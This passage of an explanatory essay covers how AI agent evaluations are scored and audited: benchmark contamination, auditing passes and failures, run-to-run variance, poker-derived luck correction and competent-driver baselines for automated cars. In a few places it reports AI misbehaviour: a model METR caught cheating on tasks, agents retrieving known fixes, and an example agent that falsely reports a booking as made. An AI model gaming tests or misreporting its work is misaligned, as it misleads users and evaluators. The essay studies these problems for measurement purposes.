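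Cursor then repeated the test with the project history sealed and internet access restricted. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent and Composer 2.5 from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point. Cursor has a commercial reason to show that a rival's score is inflated, but the result is more credible because its own model's score fell the most of any in the study.

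Retrieved fixes accounted for 63 per cent of Opus 4.8 Max's score, or about 55 of its 87 points. It lost only 14 points when Cursor restricted access, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Part of the loss may come from blocking legitimate uses of the internet.

Retrieval can still change a ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2 per cent to Opus 4.6 Max's 76.3 per cent under the standard set-up, but 71.6 to 76.1 under the restricted one.

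Looking up a fix is an agent error if the instructions prohibited it. If they allowed free use of the web, the agent did nothing wrong, but its pass is weak evidence that it can repair software.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's time horizon was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs with cheating. Even the lowest figure (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) depends on how much cheating METR detected, because undetected cheating counts as a success. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate partly reflects the test.

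### Why an audit has to include passes

Suppose an evaluator records 600 passes and 200 failures in 800 runs, for a score of 75 per cent. Reviewers examine 100 randomly chosen passes and 100 randomly chosen failures.

| Recorded verdict | Runs | Reviewed | Wrong verdicts | Estimated true successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 600 | 100 | 8 | 552 |
| Fail | 200 | 100 | 15 | 30 |

If the evaluator corrects only the failures, the score rises to 630/800, or 78.8 per cent. Correcting the passes as well gives 582/800, or 72.8 per cent, so correcting only the failures moves the score in the wrong direction.

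In general, let *p* be the recorded pass rate, *a* the share of failures that should have been passes, and *b* the share of passes that should have been failures. The corrected score is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Auditing only the failures leaves out *b* and overstates the score by *p* · *b*. For a given *b*, the error is larger for agents with higher pass rates, because they have more unchecked passes.

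The error rate among the failures in the example is close to one measured on real benchmarks. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 failed runs from five benchmarks and found that 15.3 per cent of the verdicts were wrong. The grader had rejected acceptable work in 10.7 per cent of the runs, and the task was broken in 4.7 per cent. One task asked for a computer's battery level, although the virtual machine had no battery data. Dong and colleagues note that they sampled only failures and cannot estimate how many passes were wrong, so their figure alone is not enough to calculate a corrected score.

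An evaluator can audit both verdicts by drawing separate random samples of passes and failures, each spread across tasks and agents. Reviewers should see the instructions, the trajectory and the final state, but not the verdict. For every run, they should decide whether the agent completed the task by permitted means. The evaluator then multiplies each sample's error rate by the total number of passes or failures, as in the table.

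The samples need to be fairly large. If 8 of 100 sampled passes are errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 4 to 15 per cent. Across all 600 passes, that means between 25 and 90 wrong verdicts, or 3 to 11 points of the score.

Checking suspicious passes can also catch rare faults that random samples miss. These include passes on tasks that reviewers thought impossible, passes in which the agent did almost nothing, and passes by weak agents on tasks that strong agents fail. An evaluator should report these cases separately because they are not representative of passes in general.

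The results of even a balanced audit depend on who reviews the runs and what the log contains. Dong and colleagues had two models and two groups of people review the same 104 runs, a set that deliberately included every run on which the models disagreed. The share of verdicts they judged wrong ranged from 7.7 to 20.2 per cent. When the researchers removed the screenshots from the logs, one model detected 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10.

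If the grader was wrong or crashed, the evaluator only has to regrade the runs. If the instructions or data were wrong, the agents may have acted on the mistake, so the evaluator has to repair the task and run every agent again, or remove the task for all of them. The old runs can still count toward a decision score. For example, if the answer key required breaking the company's policy and an agent obeyed the policy, the evaluator can see from the log that the agent made the right decision.

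### Whether better benchmarks would be enough

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks will not remove the need for log audits, because evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks become longer. They accept that sound tasks and graders would make audits unnecessary in theory.

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench, but faults remained even after three experts had reviewed each task. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. A benchmark can also deteriorate after its release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, notes that agents with web access may find copies of a test online, so evaluators have to keep updating their lists of blocked sites.

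Still, evaluators can find many faults before any agent runs. Tu and colleagues' audit can work from the task files alone and costs less than $15 for 50 complex tasks. When they added agents' programs and results, one model found 11 of the 12 known defects in ScienceAgentBench instead of 10, and the effect on a second benchmark was mixed. Artificial attempts such as those of Zhang and colleagues also require no agent runs. Evaluators should probably use both methods before they pay for a full evaluation.

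The evidence of how often Opus 4.8 Max retrieved its fixes was in the trajectories. Neither check would have shown this, because a copied fix can be correct and pass a good test.

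## Adjusting a score for chance events

Even after an evaluator repairs the faulty tasks and deals with the runs that broke down, a score still depends partly on luck. An agent that encounters three outages during a test may score lower than an equally good agent that encounters none. Evaluators can measure the effect of luck by repeating runs, and they can subtract the effect of some events from the score.

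### Three sources of chance

The environment produces random events, such as the timeout in the booking run. The agent adds its own randomness, because a language model draws each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution. If the same timeout happened again, the agent might look for the reservation instead of sending the false message. The choice of tasks is also partly chance. A benchmark contains a few hundred of many possible tasks, and the agent might have scored higher on a different selection.

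Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from repeated attempts at the same question from the noise due to the choice of questions. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, apply the same idea to agents. If an agent attempts each of *M* tasks *N* times, the variance of its average score is

(τ² + w/N) / M

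Here τ² measures how much the agent's true success rate varies across tasks, and *w* is the average variance of a single attempt at a fixed task. More attempts reduce *w*/*N*, but only more tasks reduce τ²/*M*.

The quantity *w* combines the environment's random events with the agent's sampling. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists the two separately, counting slow responses, rate limits and unstable replies as environmental, but does not quantify either. To separate them, an evaluator has to log or control the environment's events.

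### Variation between identical runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified change when nothing about the agent changes. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories.

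The gap between the best and worst runs of the same model and scaffold ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent, Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold, scored between 21.4 and 26.4 per cent. A developer who ran an old and a new version once each could therefore measure an improvement of 2 or 3 points when the new version was no better.

Setting the temperature to zero should make a model always choose the most likely token, but the scores varied about as much as before. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause small differences. In one task, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first agent searched a single file and inserted its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. A low temperature can also change how well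 the agent performs. DeepSWE-preview, another of the models, averaged 31.4 per cent at its usual temperature and 20.4 per cent at zero with the same scaffold.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs an evaluator needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They used the median standard deviation between runs, 1.5 points.

| Real improvement | Full runs of the benchmark per agent |
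|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |

The calculation covers only variation between runs of the same 500 tasks. Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, averaged 63.5 per cent with one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. If the 500 tasks were drawn at random from a larger population, the formula above implies that the choice of tasks adds a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation from run-to-run variation to about 0.35 points but does not reduce the variation from the choice of tasks.

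These models are weak by current standards, but newer agents' scores vary too. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, ran eight agents three times on every task. The standard deviation between rounds was 0.6 to 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last in every round because the gaps between them and their neighbours were large enough, but the agents in between swapped places.

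Giving two agents the same tasks removes much of the luck in the choice of tasks, since a hard task usually lowers both scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated a standard deviation of 2.41 for task difficulty and 0.88 for the tendency of particular models to do well on particular tasks. A paired comparison cancels the variation in difficulty, which is the larger of the two. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang found that two models typically had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant when the evaluator compared only their overall scores. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging repeated attempts reduced the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

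### The luck correction

Repeating runs is not always practical. In 2015, four professional poker players played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. The program lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, but luck in the cards affected the results so much that the loss was of only borderline statistical significance. Poker researchers therefore looked for ways to remove the effect of luck from the result of each hand.

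*Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, 2006) describes a poker hand in which Alice holds two jacks and Bob holds a six and a five. Alice bets well, but the next three cards include two sixes, and Bob wins a large pot. Zinkevich and colleagues judge that Alice outplayed Bob, because she lost less than a player normally would with her cards. Their method adjusts her result for the unlucky cards.

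The evaluator first needs a value function *V*, which estimates the agent's final score from any point in the run. For every chance event, the evaluator calculates

luck = V(after the event) − expected V before the event

The expected value is the average of *V* over everything that could have happened, weighted by probability. The adjusted score is the final score minus the luck from all the events.

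Suppose an outage occurs in 20 per cent of runs. The agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time without an outage and 40 per cent of the time with one, so its expected score before we know whether an outage will occur is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. An outage lowers the expected score from 0.8 to 0.4, so the run's luck is −0.4, and subtracting it raises the run's score by 0.4. A run without an outage has luck of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so subtracting it lowers the score by 0.1.

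| Run | Share of runs | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, no outage | 72% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Failure, no outage | 8% | 0 | −0.1 |
| Success, outage | 8% | 1 | 1.4 |
| Failure, outage | 12% | 0 | 0.4 |

The average is 0.8 in both columns, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.12. An evaluator would therefore get the same precision from 75 adjusted runs as from 100 raw ones. The remaining variance comes from the agent's sampling and from any chance events that the evaluator did not correct for.

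The correction removes the effect of having more or fewer outages than usual. Outages still lower the score at their normal rate, because the 0.8 includes them. If outages affected 30 of 100 runs, the agent would pass about 75. The adjustment would add 0.4 for each of those 30 runs and subtract 0.1 for each of the other 70, which brings the score back to 80 per cent.

### Why poor value estimates do not bias the average

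Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the adjusted score has the same average as the raw score for any value function. The proof considers one chance event at a time. Let *P*(*e*) be the probability of outcome *e*, and *V*(*e*) the estimated value after it. The average luck is

Σ P(e) · [V(e) − Σ P(e′) · V(e′)] = Σ P(e) · V(e) − Σ P(e′) · V(e′) = 0

The two sums are identical, so they cancel no matter what numbers the evaluator chose for *V*. Subtracting a term that averages zero doesn't change the average score, even when a run contains many chance events.

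Bad estimates affect only the variance. The next table keeps the same agent and 20 per cent chance of an outage, but varies the evaluator's estimates of how often the agent succeeds.

| Estimated success without / with an outage | Adjustment without / with an outage | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 / 0 | 0.8 | 0.160 |
| 0.9 / 0.4 (correct) | −0.1 / +0.4 | 0.8 | 0.120 |
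| 0.9 / 0.7 (outages seem too harmless) | −0.04 / +0.16 | 0.8 | 0.134 |
| 0.4 / 0.9 (outages seem helpful) | +0.1 / −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.280 |

An evaluator who underestimates how much outages hurt the agent still gains some precision from the correction. An evaluator who thinks outages help the agent would need more runs than with no correction, but would eventually reach the right average.

With good estimates, the adjustment can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Zinkevich and colleagues tested the method on a match between a poker expert and a program. Ruling out an even match took about 800 hands using the expert's raw winnings, but only about 100 using the adjusted winnings.

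### What AIVAT adds

The value function in that match relied on an expert's knowledge of one kind of poker. *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling, 2009) showed that a program could learn such a function from records of earlier hands. The method, MIVAT, reduced the standard deviation of results between a program and human players from 5.67 to 2.39, while the expert's function reduced it to 2.24. An evaluator of AI agents could similarly use old logs to estimate how much an outage affects an agent's score.

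MIVAT corrects for the cards but not for the players' own random choices. Good poker players vary their play to stay unpredictable, so a player may win a hand because a bluff happened to come at the right moment. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) extended the correction to these choices. An evaluator who knows that a program raises 70 per cent of the time in some situation and calls otherwise can treat that choice as another chance event.

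Opponents cannot see a player's private cards, so they would have acted the same way whatever those cards were. AIVAT therefore also averages the result over all the hands the player might have held at that point. An earlier technique did this for the final result, and AIVAT does it for each correction as well.

Burch and colleagues prove that AIVAT is unbiased by showing that each correction has a mean of zero for any fixed value function; the averaged result was already known to have the right mean. They also compared four ways of scoring the same play over a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

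| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in chips |
|---|---|
| Raw winnings | 25.96 |
| MIVAT | 21.29 |
| MIVAT, averaged over possible private cards | 16.07 |
| AIVAT | 8.10 |

The number of hands needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so cutting the standard deviation to a third reduces the data needed to about a tenth. The value function came from a heavily simplified version of the game and could not distinguish most card situations. In a much smaller game with nearly perfect value estimates, AIVAT removed more than 99 per cent of the standard deviation. When one player in that game switched to calling or raising at random, the estimates fitted less well and AIVAT removed between 48 and 75 per cent.

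The full method would be harder to apply to a language-model agent because the evaluator would need the probability and value of every action the agent might have taken, and an agent that writes its own commands has an enormous number of options. It is probably more practical to correct for logged outages and repeat runs to average out the agent's sampling.

### Fixing the value function before the test

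The average is guaranteed to be unbiased only if nobody chose the value function after seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) show what happens when this condition is broken, using 10,000 published hands played by human opponents and Pluribus, a poker program that Sandholm helped create.

Tuning the value function to minimize variance made all 14 players appear to win more than two big blinds per hand. Even a tenth of a big blind per hand is an immense win rate, and in poker one player's winnings are another's losses. Separate value functions were then tuned to support particular conclusions. For every player, one function gave overwhelming statistical evidence of winning and another gave overwhelming evidence of losing, from the same hands.

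Kim and Sandholm therefore recommend fixing the value function before anyone sees the evaluation data. An evaluator of AI agents would use earlier runs to estimate the success rates with and without an outage. If there are too few earlier runs, the evaluator can split the evaluation data into ten parts and score each part with a value function learned from the other nine, as Kim and Sandholm did in their second experiment.

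A value function is more reliable in familiar situations than in rare ones, so in that experiment Kim and Sandholm estimated the uncertainty of each hand's adjusted score and gave uncertain hands less weight. The standard error was 75 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 99 for the same value function with equal weights and 88 for the raw winnings. For the same precision, the new weighting therefore needed 43 per cent fewer hands than equal weighting and about 27 per cent fewer than the raw winnings.

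Unequal weights can also bias the average if they are correlated with the results. If an evaluator gave less weight to runs with long outages because their values were uncertain, and the agent failed most of those runs, the agent's score would rise. Kim and Sandholm estimated the bias in the poker data at about 0.003 big blinds, much less than the reduction in standard error.

The choice of method can still change the sign of a result. Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand in raw winnings, but the original AIVAT analysis, which had access to the program's own action probabilities, estimated a gain of 48 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 25. Kim and Sandholm accept that analysis as correct.

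### Skill and luck in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding the results of its actions, so it faces a similar problem. An agent that won a lottery should not conclude that it had picked good numbers. Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, treat the environment as a second player called "nature". The agent chooses an action and nature then chooses what happens next. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the total reward, or return, is

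return = average return from the start + Σ skill + Σ luck

The skill in an action is the expected return after choosing it minus the expected return before choosing. The luck in an event is defined as in the poker correction. In the outage example, a run that fails during an outage has a return of 0, which is the sum of the average of 0.8, luck of −0.4 and a remainder of −0.4. If the outage was the only chance event in the environment, the remainder is the skill term.

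The probabilities of chance events are usually unknown outside games. Pan and Schölkopf train a neural network to estimate them from recorded transitions, which helps an agent learn from runs produced by a different policy. They designed the method for training, and its "skill" term would be misleading as a grade because it compares each action with what the same agent does on average in that situation. If an agent sends a false message after every timeout, that action matches its average behavior, so its skill at that step is always zero and the harm shows up in its low average return instead.

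### When the correction gives a wrong answer

The evaluator has to know how likely each event was. In poker, the deck determines these probabilities, and an evaluator who injects faults can set them. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, which builds faults into the environment's responses. To estimate the probability of a natural outage, the evaluator needs a longer record of the service. Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example believes that outages occur in 10 per cent of runs when the true figure is 20 per cent. The expected score before the event and the adjusted average both become 0.85, which makes the adjusted average 0.05 too high.

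The correction can only help if the evaluator estimates the probability of an outage using information from outside the test. If 30 of 100 runs had an outage and the evaluator uses that count to set the probability at 30 per cent, the adjustments cancel exactly and the average score does not change.

Adjusting a score for chance events can also excuse an agent for trouble it caused. Suppose a service blocks users who send requests too quickly. A careful agent sends one request at a time and is blocked in 10 per cent of its runs, while a hasty agent sends hundreds at once and is blocked in 60 per cent. Both succeed in 90 per cent of runs without a block and 40 per cent of runs with one. Adjusting for blocks would therefore give them equal scores, although the careful agent succeeds in 85 per cent of all its runs and the hasty agent in only 60 per cent.

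| | Careful agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 85% | 60% |
| Adjusted, assuming a 10% chance of a block for both | 85% | 85% |
| Adjusted, using the chance after each agent's own requests | 85% | 60% |

The second row counts the hasty agent's extra blocks as bad luck, which removes its 25-point disadvantage. Zinkevich and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this adjustment, because the probability of each event must be conditional on everything that has happened so far, including the agent's actions. Once the hasty agent has sent its burst of requests, a block is likely, so the agent's expected score has already fallen, and that drop stays in the score because the agent's decision caused it.

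Often nobody knows exactly how an agent's behaviour changed the odds of an event, so it is safer to correct only for events whose cause is independent of the agent, such as a regional outage that the provider recorded. But if outages strike at random times, a slower agent will meet more of them per run, and using the same probability per run for every agent would hide this disadvantage of being slow.

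An adjusted score is useful as part of an average but is a poor measure of a single run. In the example, every failure during an outage scores 0.4, whether the agent retried and reported the problem honestly or invented a booking, and every success during an outage scores 1.4, even if the agent guessed. *AgentLens* (2026) classed 10.7 per cent of successful coding runs as lucky, meaning the agent reached a correct fix through a weak process, and correcting for outages would not detect them.

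Individual results can also be unstable even when the average looks steady. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of agents that use a scientific simulator, describes a case where the overall score had a standard deviation of 5.5 points between runs, while 59 per cent of the individual questions changed between right and wrong.

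## Comparing the agent with a competent operator

A luck-adjusted score is a poor way to judge a single failure, so an evaluator can instead compare the agent with a competent reference operator. The evaluator states who or what the operator is, which can be a person, a simulated person or another agent. A failure is *avoidable*, and counts against the agent, if the operator would have avoided it with the same information and time.

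The idea comes from the study of human error. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason recommended a *substitution test*, which he credited to Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the person who made the error with someone from the same field of similar qualifications and experience. If the replacement would probably have done the same, given how events looked at the time, there is little point in blaming the individual. For example, if most nurses on a dark ward would have confused two similar bottles, the hospital should change the bottles or the lighting.

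The test is vulnerable to hindsight bias, because an investigator who already knows about the accident can easily imagine a replacement who would have foreseen it. Regulators and developers of automated vehicles have tried to solve this problem by defining the replacement as a mathematical model that anyone can run on the same traffic situation.

### The driver in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. These systems must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision is preventable if a simulated "competent and careful" human driver would have avoided it, and the regulation includes two models of that driver as guidance.

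One of them, which can be called the threshold model, works as follows when another car cuts in:

1. The driver ignores sideways movement until the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. The driver brakes only if the cars are less than 2 seconds from colliding at their current speeds.
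4. Braking reaches 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², after 0.6 seconds. The driver never swerves.

In an invented collision, an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a car in the next lane is travelling at 20 m/s. The slower car moves steadily sideways at 1 m/s into the automated car's lane. The gap between them is 20 m when the slower car passes the 0.375 m mark, and the automated car hits it. The table shows what the threshold model's driver would have done.

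| Time after the 0.375 m mark | Simulated driver | Gap | Closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Starts to assess the risk | 20.0 m | 10.0 m/s |
| 0.40 s | Recognises the risk | 16.0 m | 10.0 m/s |
| 1.15 s | Starts braking | 8.5 m | 10.0 m/s |
| 1.75 s | Reaches full braking | 3.0 m | 7.7 m/s |
| 2.26 s | Hits the other car | 0 m | 3.8 m/s |

The driver needs 11.5 m before braking starts and 9.5 m to match the other car's speed, a total gap of 21 m. The collision was therefore unpreventable with a gap of 20 m, but would have been preventable with one of 25 m.

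The regulation's other model, the anticipatory one, leads to the opposite conclusion. Its driver predicts where the other car is heading and can react as soon as that car starts to move sideways. The reaction still takes 0.75 seconds, but braking begins 0.375 seconds after the other car passes the mark instead of 1.15 seconds. Even braking at 4 m/s², which the regulation treats as comfortable, this driver would keep a gap of about 2 m.

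The main text of the regulation also contains a formula for cut-ins. The automated car must avoid the collision if, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking, the time to collision is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second and 6 m/s² is the assumed braking. The duty applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the other car keeps a steady, lower speed. In the example the limit is 1.18 seconds. If the lanes are 3.5 m wide and the cars 1.8 m wide, the time to collision at that moment is 1.23 seconds. The automated car therefore had a duty to avoid the collision, although one of the regulation's own model drivers would have crashed.

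Real cars seldom move sideways at a constant speed. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compared recorded traffic with versions reduced to a few parameters, as in this example, and found that the simplification can affect how the model drivers perform. A similar formula in a draft EU regulation starts the duty only once the other car is 30 cm into the lane, which *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) criticised as arbitrary.

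### Testing the model drivers against people

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real cut-ins that had nearly ended in a crash. They reconstructed each event from video, removed the human driver's braking and let each model drive instead. The human drivers had avoided a crash in all 38 events, 24 of which would have ended in one if nobody had reacted.

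The threshold model's driver crashed in three of those 24. It braked in 34 events, later than the person had in 27 of them, and the median delay across the 34 was half a second. In all three crashes the other car was moving sideways relatively fast, and the model's reaction time doesn't get shorter when a situation is more urgent. The anticipatory model's driver never crashed, but it braked earlier than the person in 28 of the 38 events. In one case it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

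Both errors matter for a verdict on an automated car. A grader using the threshold model would excuse some crashes that ordinary drivers avoid. A grader using the anticipatory model might blame a car for a crash that no human could have prevented, because the modeled driver had already slowed down in response to a harmless drift. The test covered only one type of conflict. Olleja and colleagues think the human drivers in it were roughly average or worse, which makes the threshold model's late braking harder to defend.

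### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, developed its own reference model of a driver, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict). The modeled driver's response time depends on how quickly evidence of danger builds up, and the driver can swerve as well as brake. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an always-attentive driver who does not exist in the human population.

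Scanlon and colleagues began with all 107 fatal collisions in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing that Waymo would use the results. Scanlon and colleagues then replaced one of the original drivers with a simulated Waymo driver. In 16 simulations, the Waymo driver had to brake or swerve urgently because another road user did something unexpected. They reran these 16 with the NIEON driver in control.

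| | Waymo car | NIEON driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

The Waymo car also had the lower injury risk in each event. But it prevented only two more collisions, and all four researchers worked for Waymo and used its simulator. They made some cautious assumptions, such as giving the car slower processing times than usual. The simulations date from about 2022 and do not describe the company's current software.

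The comparison covers only the emergency. The NIEON driver starts with the Waymo car's speed and position, so if the car approached too fast, the NIEON driver did too. This is a sensible way to isolate reactions, but it can't show whether a careful driver would have got into the emergency at all.

### The Santa Monica collision

That limitation mattered on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old pupil near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had run into the road from behind a large SUV and suffered minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said its peer-reviewed model showed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

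Techyes' *Waymo robotaxi hits child school santa monica nhtsa* (2026) reported that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" before the child appeared, given that it was so close to a school at drop-off time. The agency was also examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, including whether they keep to speed limits. Some critics wanted Waymo's service suspended, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*.

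The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents separately, published preliminary facts in March. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) puts the car's speed at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane, and the girl had just got out of the last one. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause.

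By a rough calculation, a car that began braking at the same point from 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever the starting speed. The square of the Waymo car's speed fell by at least 17² − 6² = 253 between the start of braking and the impact, which is more than 15² = 225. This assumes that she would have been in the same place, which a proper reconstruction would have to check.

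If Waymo used the method in its published study, the modelled human also approached at 17 mph. The 14 mph figure may then be a fair estimate of how a human would have reacted from that speed, which would support the claim that the car braked well. But a competent driver might have slowed down beside a queue of cars dropping off children, so the figure would not show that the collision was unavoidable.

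### Fault under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Investigators can also assign fault without asking what a human would have done. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, does this with rules about distance and right of way. A simplified version of its safe following distance is

d = v_r · ρ + v_r² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

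Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear driver's response time, *b* is how hard the rear car can be relied on to brake, and *B* is the hardest the front car might brake. The full formula also allows for the rear car speeding up during the response time. In the earlier cut-in, with ρ = 0.75 s, *b* = 6 m/s² and *B* = 7 m/s², the safe distance is 69 m. The other driver cut in less than 20 m ahead and is therefore at fault, even though the driver in the anticipatory model would have avoided the collision.

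The difference is clearer at a traffic light. Suppose a driver with a green light approaches a junction at 13 m/s (47 km/h), within the limit, and another car runs the red light. The driver can see the other car from 40 m away but assumes it will stop, and hits it. The first driver has broken no rule of distance or right of way, and the other driver caused the emergency. But with the threshold model's reaction time and braking, the first driver could have stopped in about 30 m and avoided the collision.

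RSS also includes a general rule that drivers must avoid a collision if they can do so without causing another, and Regulation 157 imposes a similar duty. But to apply that rule, an investigator has to decide what the driver could have done in the time available, which again requires a reference operator.

Everyone can know fault rules in advance, and the rules don't require a model of human reactions. MASEval's rule for failed tool calls has the same advantages but, like fault rules, can excuse an avoidable failure.

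### Who sets the standard

Whether the invented cut-in was preventable depended on which driver the evaluator chose. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) found the same strong dependence when it estimated the probability that an attentive driver could avoid a collision. An evaluator can therefore decide many verdicts in advance by choosing the reference operator.

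Developers currently have much of that choice. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo sets the strictness of its test by adjusting the NIEON driver's response time, which is similar to choosing a faster or slower percentile of human drivers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for UN guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they define and apply the "competent and careful" driver, with no single method presumed better.

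Peer review helps only partly. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, ReD, based on *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications*. Four of the paper's seven authors worked at Waymo. The journal's reviewers could examine whether the model resembles human behaviour, but they did not check how the company later applies it to a particular crash. To check that, an outside investigator would need the reconstruction, the model's settings and the software. Reporting the verdict under more than one reference driver would also help.

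A human may be the wrong standard for a machine that reacts faster. If an automated car started braking 0.3 seconds after the other car passed the 0.375 m mark, and braked as hard as the driver in the threshold model, it would need a gap of only 12.5 m to avoid a crash. At gaps between 12.5 and 21 m, a grader using the human standard would excuse a crash that this car should have avoided. Under Regulation 157, automated systems are expected to prevent some collisions that are "unpreventable" by human standards.

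People also have advantages over machines, such as knowing from experience what children do outside a school. A human standard seems reasonable for deciding whether a car may replace human drivers, but a well-designed machine is probably a more useful comparison for deciding whether the car's developer could have done better.

### Human and peer baselines for software agents

Software agents have no equivalent of the Regulation 157 driver, so an evaluator has to measure what a competent operator would do. The most direct method is to put people in the same faulty environment. In the booking run, the evaluator could restore the test to the moment after the timeout and give 20 experienced booking clerks the agent's instructions, tools and error message. The clerks should see only what the agent saw, and they should not be able to phone the airline if the agent couldn't.

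Suppose 18 of the 20 clerks check for the reservation or tell the customer that the booking is uncertain, and the other two say that the flight is booked. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share who avoid the false message is 68 to 99 per cent. The false message was therefore avoidable if the evaluator's stated standard was that most clerks would avoid the error. If the service stayed down and none of the clerks could book the flight, the missing booking was unavoidable. The evaluator therefore has to apply the test to each fault separately.

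Giving people and agents the same number of actions is usually fairer than giving them the same amount of time, unless the task has a real deadline, because an agent can read a long error message almost instantly. The evaluator also has to decide how much the people may know, since outside experts like those METR hires may miss a problem that a regular employee would recognise.

Other agents are cheaper to test than people. In Anthropic's experiment with memory limits, some models avoided the crash by writing the mathematics themselves. Their success shows that avoiding the crash was possible, but not that a competent agent would have chosen that approach, especially if nothing revealed the limit. A single success may be luck, so an evaluator should run each peer agent several times.

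If every peer fails, the failure may still be avoidable. Models often share weaknesses, such as accepting a plausible wrong value from a tool, and a person might notice the problem at once. Every peer may also fail because the task itself is faulty. Newer models may easily avoid a failure that no agent could avoid last year, so the evaluator has to name each peer's version and the test date.

As in the Santa Monica case, the result depends on where the comparison starts. The hasty agent sends hundreds of requests at once until a service blocks it. If a clerk takes over after the block, the comparison tests only how the agent responded to it. There may be nothing left to do except report the block, so the agent seems to have done as well as a competent person. Starting the clerk from the original instruction tests whether the agent should have avoided the block, since a clerk who sends one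 request at a time will probably never trigger it.

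## Finding the decisive step in a transcript

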